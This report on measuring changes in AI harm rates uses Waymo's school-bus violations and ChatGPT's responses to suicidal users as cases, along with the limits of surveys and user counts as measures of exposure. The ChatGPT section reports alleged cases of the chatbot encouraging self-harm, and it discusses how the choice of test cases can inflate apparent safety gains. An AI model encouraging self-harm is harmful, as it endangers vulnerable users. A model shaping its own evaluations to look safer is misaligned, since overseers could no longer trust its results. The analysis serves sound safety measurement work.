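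Waymo traced one cause to a software release that it had deployed widely in mid-September. Cars stopped for a bus, but the software wrongly classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the company did not file the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, until 10 December. A forecaster who dated the fix by the recall would count more than three weeks of driving with the fix as driving before it.

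Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on Austin's school buses filmed the violations and that the school district passed them to the police. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix.

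Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had an appropriate software fix. A single filmed violation showed that the fix had not ended the problem. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout finished, another Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

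It takes more data to tell whether violations became rarer. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, five more than on 20 November. Holidays took up roughly three of those eight weeks. At 1.5 violations per school week, the other five weeks would have brought 7.5 violations without any improvement. At that rate, five or fewer violations would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The 95% interval for the safety multiplier runs from about 0.2 to 1.6, so the fix may have prevented most violations or none.

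The fix also addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the faulty behaviour, compared with the district's 19 violations. If all 12 came from Austin and none of the other seven violations had the same cause, even a perfect repair would have left a multiplier of 7 ÷ 19, or 0.37. Five violations in five weeks are consistent with that multiplier.

One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the event. Fixing the software's reasoning about blocked buses could not have prevented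 the assistant's mistake.

Waymo and the district had also tried a direct test. The district provided seven school buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed. A test that small can easily miss a rare failure. If a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a bus, 100 test encounters have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Waymo says in Education Week that its cars meet school buses on the road thousands of times a week.

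### Most incidents came after the fix

The NTSB added another Austin violation, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November, according to the agency filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

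Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The 2025–26 school year was about 13 weeks old when Waymo finished the rollout, and about 35 more school weeks had passed by the time NHTSA opened the query. At a constant weekly rate, 73% of the incidents would fall in the later period. Even if the fix had cut the rate by 60%, slightly more than half of the incidents would still fall in that period.

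If the incidents stopped in March, as Waymo says, those after the November fix all happened within about 14 school weeks, roughly as long as the period before it. A majority of incidents after the fix would then suggest that the November software achieved little, unless the fleet also encountered many more buses. The two statements are consistent if a later change was mainly responsible for stopping the incidents.

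The lack of citations since March is fairly strong evidence of improvement by then. At the old Austin rate, there would have been 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November. If each violation led to a citation, zero citations would put the multiplier below about 0.1. But the citation count comes from Waymo itself, and the police may not cite every violation. Waymo's first known case of the faulty behaviour, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

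No more than 10 of Austin's first 24 violations happened after the rollout began, so the majority that NHTSA counted after the rollout must include incidents later than those 24, incidents in other places or cases without citations. Atlanta's schools had reported six violations by 5 December 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo about every alleged incident it knew of, including those in which a car passed a bus that was beginning to extend its stop arm.

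NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Those encounters measure exposure better than miles do, because a robotaxi can drive all night without encountering one.

### From violations to injuries

Under the detection limit from the Cruise case, a forecaster needs about 20 expected incidents to recognise that the incident rate has halved. At 1.5 violations a week, that takes about 13 school weeks. If one violation in 1,000 injured someone, Austin would have one such injury in about 18 years, and a forecaster relying on injuries would wait more than 300 years for 20.

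The drawback of that speed is that nobody knows how many violations lead to an injury. Waymo reported no collisions related to the faulty behaviour, but even if each of the 12 cited violations had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none. The absence of collisions is therefore very weak evidence about the risk per violation.

Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, so their violations may well be less dangerous than a distracted driver's. But Austin ISD described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman estimated that Waymo's violation record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though that does not mean its cars were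 ten times as likely to injure a child.

A forecaster can still use a fall in violations to estimate a relative fall in injuries:

*injury multiplier = violation multiplier × change in injuries per violation*

Halving violations should halve injuries only if the remaining violations are, on average, as dangerous as before. Suppose that in 90% of violations the car stops but leaves too early, that in the other 10% it never detects the bus, and that the second kind is nine times as likely to injure someone. Each kind then causes half the injuries, so a fix that eliminates early departures would prevent 90% of violations but only 50% of injuries.

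### When the rule for counting crashes changes

Crashes reach NHTSA through a different process. Since 2021, a standing order from the agency has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo filed a crash report five days later, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

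An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report a driverless-car crash whose only consequence is property damage of $1,000 or less. For driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Reports would therefore fall even if the cars crashed as often as before.

The change affects any extension of the Tesla comparison beyond mid-2025, because NHTSA took the 20 crashes mainly from these reports. If a Tesla on Autopilot slid off a wet road in 2024 and needed a tow, the crash counted. An identical crash in 2026 would count only if it also met another criterion, such as an airbag deployment or an injury requiring hospital treatment.

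Suppose that a company reported 100 crashes a month under an old rule and 45 under a new one, and that 40 of the original 100 would not have qualified under the new rule:

| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent safety multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Old crashes recounted under the new rule | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployments only | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |

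The first row combines the effect of the new rule with a real improvement. The second row isolates the improvement by applying the same rule to both periods. This requires old reports detailed enough to show which crashes would still qualify. If 10 of the 40 excluded crashes had no damage estimate, some of them might belong in the recount. The comparable baseline would then lie between 60 and 70, and the multiplier between 0.64 and 0.75.

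The third row avoids that problem by using only crashes that companies had to report under both rules. But with 12 crashes before and 9 after, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.8. Airbag crashes are also more severe than most, so a fix that prevented only minor bumps would not reduce them. Forecasters should make both comparisons where they can. If all reports fall sharply on the amendment's effective date while airbag crashes stay level, the new rule is a more likely explanation than the software fix.

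The number of reports can change without any amendment, because a company has to learn of a crash before it can report it. NHTSA asked Tesla which sources it used to find crashes, how often it searched them and when it changed its methods.

### Comparing cars during a rollout

A staged rollout avoids many of these problems because cars with the old and new software drive during the same weeks, in the same weather and under the same reporting rules. The safety multiplier is then the crash rate of updated cars divided by the crash rate of cars not yet updated. As in the comparison of platforms with different deepfake policies, missing reports cancel out if the same share is missing from both groups.

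Suppose that a fleet drives 300 million miles during the rollout, with 0.4 crashes per million miles on the old software and 0.2 on the new:

| Share of miles with the new software | Crashes with new software | Crashes with old software | Safety multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.93 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.78 |

An even split gives the more precise estimate because neither group is small. Tesla's rollout looked more like the first row, with 90% of cars updated within four months. The weekly mileage that NHTSA requested would allow this kind of comparison, but the remaining 10% may not have been typical, since owners who don't install an update may drive less or use Autopilot differently.

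Waymo could solve that problem by choosing at random which cars receive an update first, since it owns all the cars in its recall. It should randomize within each city, because updating Austin before Atlanta would mix the effect of the software with differences between the cities. Analysts should also classify each incident by the software the car was running at the time. Every car has the fix by the end of the rollout, but a violation on the first day may have happened under the old version.

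NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident. The five violations that Austin recorded after 5 November illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose all five happened while half of the encounters with buses involved updated cars. If the fix had no effect, the chance that all five cars were running the old software would be 1 in 32. Finding that pattern would be good evidence that the fix worked, even with so few incidents.

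A planned comparison in Austin would have been slow, however. With two equal groups of cars and 1.5 violations a week, detecting a halving of the violation rate would take about 50 school weeks, and half the cars would keep a known defect throughout. A company could hardly justify that near schools. It could instead delay the update for some cars by a week or two and count a more frequent event, such as the software planning to drive on before the bus has turned off its lights, even if a safeguard stops the car.

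## ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users before and after the 2025 safeguards

ChatGPT's bad responses to suicidal users occur in private conversations, so only OpenAI can measure how often they happen across all its users. The public learns of individual cases from lawsuits and news reports, often many months later. By contrast, Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations without the company's help because bus cameras filmed them.

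OpenAI changed ChatGPT's safeguards several times between August and October 2025, then published measurements that showed a large improvement. This gave forecasters a leading indicator within weeks, but the measurements came from OpenAI itself and covered ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to users.

### The changes of August to October 2025

Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions and to point users to crisis lines, according to its post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). OpenAI admitted in the same post that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later.

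That month, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it was starting to route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October, it released an updated GPT-5 developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The changes came so close together that nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

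### How OpenAI measured the improvement

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

Such rare conversations are hard to count. If detection software flagged 150 of every 100,000 users but wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about 100 of the 150 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find most real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

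OpenAI judged the answers by applying its own criteria to live conversations, running automated tests on difficult ones and asking clinicians to rate 630 responses. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds two older self-harm tests, which language models graded.

| October model compared with | Evidence | Fall in undesired answers | Multiplier for undesired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 of August | Live conversations | 65% | 0.35 |
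| GPT-5 of August | Over 1,000 difficult conversations (23% to 9% undesired) | 61% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 of August | Self-harm intent test (12.6% to 6.7%) | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 of August | Self-harm instructions test (19.5% to 11%) | 44% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | 52% | 0.48 |

All five results show an improvement, but they are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, so they should have found a larger fall than the 65% in live conversations, but they found a smaller one.

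The clinicians rated unusually difficult cases, which may explain the difference. Imperfect grading can also hide part of an improvement, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that undesired answers fall from 20% to 5%, and that graders misjudge 10% of desired answers and 10% of undesired ones. They would mark 26% of answers as undesired before the change and 14% after it, so a true fall of 75% would look like a fall of 46%.

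The difficult conversations are also weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI chose them because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that their error rates do not represent its normal traffic. For live conversations, it published only the relative fall in undesired answers. The same fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people affected would differ tenfold.

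Outsiders could check very little of OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI defined an undesired answer, wrote the detection software, chose the test conversations and recruited the clinicians, whom it describes as independent. Anyone can send ChatGPT a test prompt, but a bad answer shows only that failure is possible. Measuring how often ChatGPT fails requires a sample of real conversations.

### Later figures from OpenAI

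OpenAI has continued to publish test results, but they are hard to combine into one series because the tests have changed. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that one version of GPT-5.1 had become worse at handling self-harm prompts that included images. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% on a self-harm test, and OpenAI described the model's overall results as on par with its predecessor's. *GPT 5.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, also saw no improvement on the self-harm measures. OpenAI tested a faster version of GPT-5.5 with real users and observed no increase in undesired self-harm responses.

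ChatGPT's safety scores depend heavily on the test. In October 2025, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, so the earlier version could have responded safely in at most two-thirds of them. The 2026 test concentrated on danger that became clear only gradually, and it was probably much harder.

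Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, but OpenAI did not include dedicated tests for users under 18 in its safety results until August 2026, so the 2025 figures include no separate estimate for them.

### Lawsuits and database entries about earlier conversations

Legal action against OpenAI grew long after the company announced its improvements. Eight US states sued it on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of lawsuits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm. No court has established the allegations. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed one of the earlier private lawsuits in 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

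A lawsuit's filing date is weak evidence of which safeguards were in place. The parents of Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy, sued in October 2026 over medical advice that GPT-4o had allegedly given her that January. OpenAI did not remove that model from the consumer version of ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her case did not involve suicide, but it shows that a user can talk to ChatGPT after a safety update without using the updated model.

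Another lawsuit from October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death from January. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation representing the family, announced the case along with two others.

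If the family's account is right, the 2025 safeguards did not prevent every dangerous failure. But one case cannot show how often failures happen. With hundreds of millions of users, new cases would still occur even if undesired answers had become much rarer.

A different problem with the incident databases is that many entries don't describe individual cases. Of the twelve entries for 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question about chatbots and self-harm, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and three combine many people's experiences into one story. One of the combined entries is OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Forecasters needed that statistic, but publishing it added an incident to the company's record.

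The OECD's monitor exaggerated the trend even more. A search found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and combined stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Six individual cases a year are far too few to test a safeguard. Recognising a halving requires about 20 expected incidents, which would take more than three years to accumulate at that rate.

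### Framing a monitoring question

Because incident counts are so limited, Mengesha and colleagues start from a precisely worded question. Their method, SORT, has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For this case, they ask how many conversations per calendar year meet these conditions:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
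| Opportunity | The user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | 2024 compared with 2025 |

The subject and opportunity define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. Mathias Habib's conversations would fall outside this question because he did not live in the United States. A conversation with a poor answer counts even if the user came to no harm.

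The researchers then look for the best available evidence. They prefer a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, followed by expert judgement. If even experts cannot narrow the answer to within a factor of 100, the researchers decline to estimate it. Otherwise, they compare the trends in exposure and in the harm rate, which gives four possible trajectories:

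| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

These names describe how harm is changing relative to use, not how much harm there is. "Mitigating" can apply even when more people are being harmed than before, as long as use has grown faster than harm.

### From weekly users to 4 million undesired conversations

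No public source counts conversations of this kind, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial sources. They took the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale that number up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, though such user counts have their own problems.

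They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every week of both years. This gave about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end, for a total of roughly 4 million in the first year and 12 million in the second. They multiplied the monthly figures by an assumed share of undesired responses to get the 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations.

The harm rate therefore fell to about 0.56 of its former level. (To divide the growth in harm by the growth in exposure, the paper should have printed 1.7 ÷ 3 instead of 3 ÷ 1.7, but its result of 0.55 is nearly right.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating.

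The incident databases have almost no influence on this result. They give only a minimum for the number of harmful conversations, and even the 10,014 that a language model counted in the 2025 entries is far below 4 million. The number of users mostly cancels out when harm is divided by exposure, though busier months carry more weight. The estimated improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures on how its models respond.

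With the paper's formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the simulation's outcomes, rises in 14% and stays roughly level in 4%. The researchers report different percentages (58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating) because they subtract the 14% from the 82% and count only the remaining 68% as classifiable, so that conflicting results lower the stated confidence. A forecaster who wants the probability that the harm rate fell, given the researchers' assumptions, should use about 82%.

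The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. This makes the harm rate look more uncertain than it would be if only the user counts were uncertain. But the simulation makes no separate allowance for the possibility that OpenAI's tests poorly represent real conversations.

The method gives a firmer answer where official data exist. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues used 537 crash reports to NHTSA for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The result was 91% mitigating, though part of that fall may come from the narrower reporting rule of June 2025. AI-enabled cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition and deepfake investment scams were unclassifiable.

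### What the yearly average hides

The estimated harm rate of 33% for 2025 does not describe any part of that year. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Spreading the 12 million conversations over the year in line with steady growth gives approximately these figures:

| Period in 2025 | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Undesired conversations |
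|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| Whole year | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

About 80% of the estimated harm happened before GPT-5 became the default model. On these assumptions, US users still had more than 100,000 undesired conversations a month at the end of the year, enough to keep producing new cases.

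Now suppose that a forecaster expects 20 million relevant conversations in 2026:

| Basis for the 2026 forecast | Undesired share | Undesired conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2025 | 33% | 6.7 million |
| Fall from 2024 to 2025 repeated | 19% | 3.7 million |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 8% | 1.6 million |

The forecast based on the yearly average is about four times the one based on the last quarter. Extrapolating the yearly trend does not solve the problem, because the trend's size depends on when in the year the safeguards changed. If OpenAI had made the same changes in January, the 2025 average would have been far lower and the apparent trend far steeper.

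The yearly average will also distort the next comparison. If the share stays at 8% throughout 2026, the harm rate will appear to have fallen by three-quarters, even though nothing changed that year. If safeguards deteriorate and the share rises to 20%, the yearly comparison will still show an improvement, from 33% to 20%, although the rate will be two and a half times what it was in late 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect changes within a period, but quarterly estimates would have shown the drop during 2025.

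### The assumptions behind the 8%

The latest rate is the better starting point for a forecast, but only if it is roughly correct. The 8% figure appears to come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, where 9% of the October model's answers were undesired. The true share in ordinary conversations may be much lower. If every period's share is too high by the same factor, correcting the shares would lower all the totals but leave the fourfold ratio between the forecasts unchanged.

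The size of the fall is also uncertain. A fall from 60% to 8% means 87% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 52% fewer. A 52% cut from the initial 60% would leave 29%, not 8%. Mengesha and colleagues caution that OpenAI reported some percentages only as graphs or relative changes, and it published no figures for models before GPT-4o.

Another assumption is that everyone used ChatGPT's default model. Wan's case shows that some people were still using GPT-4o in 2026. The effect on self-harm conversations may have been limited, because OpenAI says it also redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But the company did not say how many it redirected.

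The largest assumption concerns other companies. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published no comparable data for Gemini. If ChatGPT's undesired share fell to 8% while the other 40% of the market stayed at 60%, the overall share would be:

*0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 60% = 29%*

At a rate of 29%, 20 million conversations would include 5.8 million undesired ones instead of 1.6 million. Other chatbots may have improved too, so 29% is not a best estimate. But the assumption about competitors matters almost as much as the choice between the yearly average and the latest quarter. A forecaster interested only in ChatGPT can avoid that assumption by limiting the monitoring question to ChatGPT.

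### When better answers mean less harm

A forecaster who uses OpenAI's measurements in place of data on actual harm has to assume, as with Waymo's violations, that the remaining failures are as dangerous on average as the old ones. That is doubtful here because OpenAI counts any response that does not fully comply with its desired behaviour, which may range from a clumsy answer to one that encourages suicide. If an update mainly removes the clumsy answers, the measure improves much more than users' safety does.

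Long conversations make an unsafe message more likely. If 99% of a chatbot's messages were safe and failures were independent, a conversation with 200 chatbot messages would have an 87% chance of containing at least one unsafe message. For its tests with simulated users, OpenAI reports the share of messages that comply with its policy, which can be high even if most long conversations contain a violation. The share of conversations without a serious failure would be a better guide to harm.

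A company's choice of test cases can also make its models appear to improve. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and the company builds a test from prompts on which the old model failed. The old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI says it built its tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. On two tests that were new in October, scores rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance. On the older self-harm tests, they rose only from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. OpenAI may have made more progress in the new areas, but the choice of cases probably explains some of the difference.

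People can also respond to a safeguard in ways that the measure misses. Someone who keeps receiving hotline numbers may move to a less careful chatbot or describe their situation as fiction. ChatGPT's figures would improve in both cases, because conversations on another chatbot aren't in its data and those framed as fiction may not be detected. The measure can also miss benefits, such as when a reminder to take a break ends a dangerous conversation without changing the quality of any answer.

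OpenAI's figures are most useful for estimating a recent change in ChatGPT's behaviour, especially where live conversations and several tests show the same change. They are much weaker evidence about the number of people harmed. OpenAI could make them more reliable by running the same unpublished tests on each model and letting outside clinicians grade a random sample of anonymised conversations from before and after each update. Researchers would also need to follow up a sample of consenting users to learn whether fewer bad answers lead to fewer attempts at self-harm.

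## Adoption surveys and user counts as measures of exposure

The estimate of 12 million US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025 started from user counts. In most areas of AI, forecasters also have to divide incident counts by whatever usage figure they can find, usually from an adoption survey or a company's user count. These figures can be months old, and they can change because someone counted differently rather than because people used AI more.

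### The Census Bureau's change of question

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its question originally covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function", which includes marketing and accounting. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share then jumped to 17.3% and reached 21.8% by late July 2026.

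A forecaster who joined the two series would conclude that adoption had more than doubled in ten months, from 10% to 21.8%. If real adoption rose by only 26% (the growth from 17.3% to 21.8%) and incidents at businesses rose by the same percentage, the harm rate would not have changed. Dividing incidents by the joined series would still show a 42% fall in the rate.

To splice the series, the forecaster has to raise the old figures to the level of the new question:

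*spliced figure = old figure × (first result with the new question ÷ what the old question would have shown at that time)*

Nobody knows exactly what the old question would have shown when the new one began. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* notes that a government shutdown interrupted the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so about two months separate the old question's last results from the new question's first ones. If adoption stood still in those months, the ratio is 17.3 ÷ 10 = 1.73. If it kept growing at its earlier pace, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts at 68% a year, the old question would have shown 10.9% and the ratio is 1.59. Adoption therefore grew by between 26% and 37% from September to July.

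A single ratio does not work for every industry. Allen found that when the question changed, reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Applying a ratio of 1.73 to both would leave a false rise of 50% in manufacturing and a false fall of 15% in professional services.

Borrowing a ratio from another country is even riskier. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the European pattern would have predicted US adoption of about 45% under the broader survey question, but the actual result was 17%.

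The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence" and explains that this is the new name for AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "yes" answers then fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

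### What 1.2 billion weekly users leave out

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site. That is a rise of 50%, but users are only one part of exposure:

*exposure = users × conversations or tasks per user × share of these in which the harm could occur*

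The other two parts can grow much faster. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. The change is larger for Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. If both figures apply to the same group, the number of people delegating such long tasks grew about fiftyfold. Over roughly the same months, ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about a tenth.

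More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, yet each counts as one user. Exposure also depends on which tools agents can access. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes personal agents called dots, which act without being prompted. With permission, they can sign in to websites and pay for purchases that the user confirms. Someone who starts using a dot still counts as one weekly user, even though they now have an agent that could misuse an account.

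Better denominators count the situations in which a particular harm could happen:

| Harm | Easily available figure | Closer to the opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crash | Cars in the fleet | Autonomous miles |
| Harmful answer to a suicidal user | Weekly users | Logged conversations showing suicidal thoughts |
| Agent breaking into a computer system | Users of the agent | Agent runs with internet access |
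| Fraud with a cloned voice | Adult population | Calls made with a cloned voice |

For voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend only by using the whole population that criminals might target as the measure of exposure. That population barely changes from year to year, so if criminals made twice as many calls with the same success rate, the harm rate would appear to double even though only the number of attempts had changed.

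Even the number of agent runs can be a misleading measure of exposure if runs get longer. An eight-hour run gives an agent many more chances to do damage than a five-minute one, so developers should also publish the hours run or the number of actions taken.

### What developers publish, and when

OpenAI now publishes regular usage data through a programme called Signals, but the fastest figures are not the closest to harm:

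| Figure | Newest data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | To 4 October 2026 | 22 October | 18 days |
| Signals: topics of ChatGPT messages | September 2026 | 26 October | 26 days |
| Signals: use by country | June 2026 | August | 1 to 2 months |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Varies | When OpenAI announces them | Up to 6 months between updates in 2026 |

The topic data come from a fixed sample of a million messages a month, so they show how the mix of topics changes but not how many messages people sent in total. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains that the sample covers only adults' individual accounts and leaves out Codex and the Enterprise plan, so it misses much of the growth in agents.

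The October release also revised figures for earlier months, so forecasters should save each release. The Signals figures differ from those in a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, although both used the same instructions to classify messages. In the paper, the share of use devoted to seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. In Signals, it rose from 16.7% to 18.3% over almost the same period. Someone forecasting harm from false answers would therefore estimate that this share grew by either 71% or 10%, depending on the source.

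Companies can also change how they define users between announcements. In June 2026, OpenAI reported one billion monthly users instead of a weekly figure, according to Mediasat. A monthly count includes people who skip a week, so treating it as weekly would overstate exposure in June and understate growth since then. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but did not separate consumers from businesses.

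### The error from an old exposure figure

Suppose a chatbot had 10 million risky conversations in a month and 200 incidents, or 20 per million. Exposure triples every year, so six months later there are 10 × √3 = 17.3 million conversations a month. Meanwhile, a new safeguard has cut the harm rate by 42%, to about 11.5 per million, so the monthly number of incidents is still 200.

If the newest available exposure figure is six months old, the forecaster divides 200 by 10 million and gets 20 per million again. The true rate is overstated by a factor of 1.73, which is just enough to hide the whole improvement. In general:

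*overstatement = (yearly growth factor)^(age of the figure in months ÷ 12)*

| Growth in exposure | Figure 1 month old | 3 months old | 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (ChatGPT's weekly users) | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.73 |
| 25-fold a year (Codex users, if the early 2026 pace continued) | 1.31 | 2.24 | 5.00 |

In the last row, a six-month-old figure would hide an 80% reduction in harm. Delay matters most for agents, where use is growing fastest.

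The error partly cancels out if the forecaster makes it consistently. Using six-month-old figures both before and after the safeguard would overstate both rates by a factor of 1.73, so their ratio would be correct if growth stayed constant. The usual mistake is to use an up-to-date figure for the earlier period and an old one for the latest period.

Missing incident reports lower the estimated harm rate. If only 58% of the latest incidents had reached the database, the undercount would almost exactly cancel the overstatement. The estimate would look right, but it would rise as reports came in. Correcting only one of the two delays can therefore make an estimate worse.

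### When users grow faster than risky use

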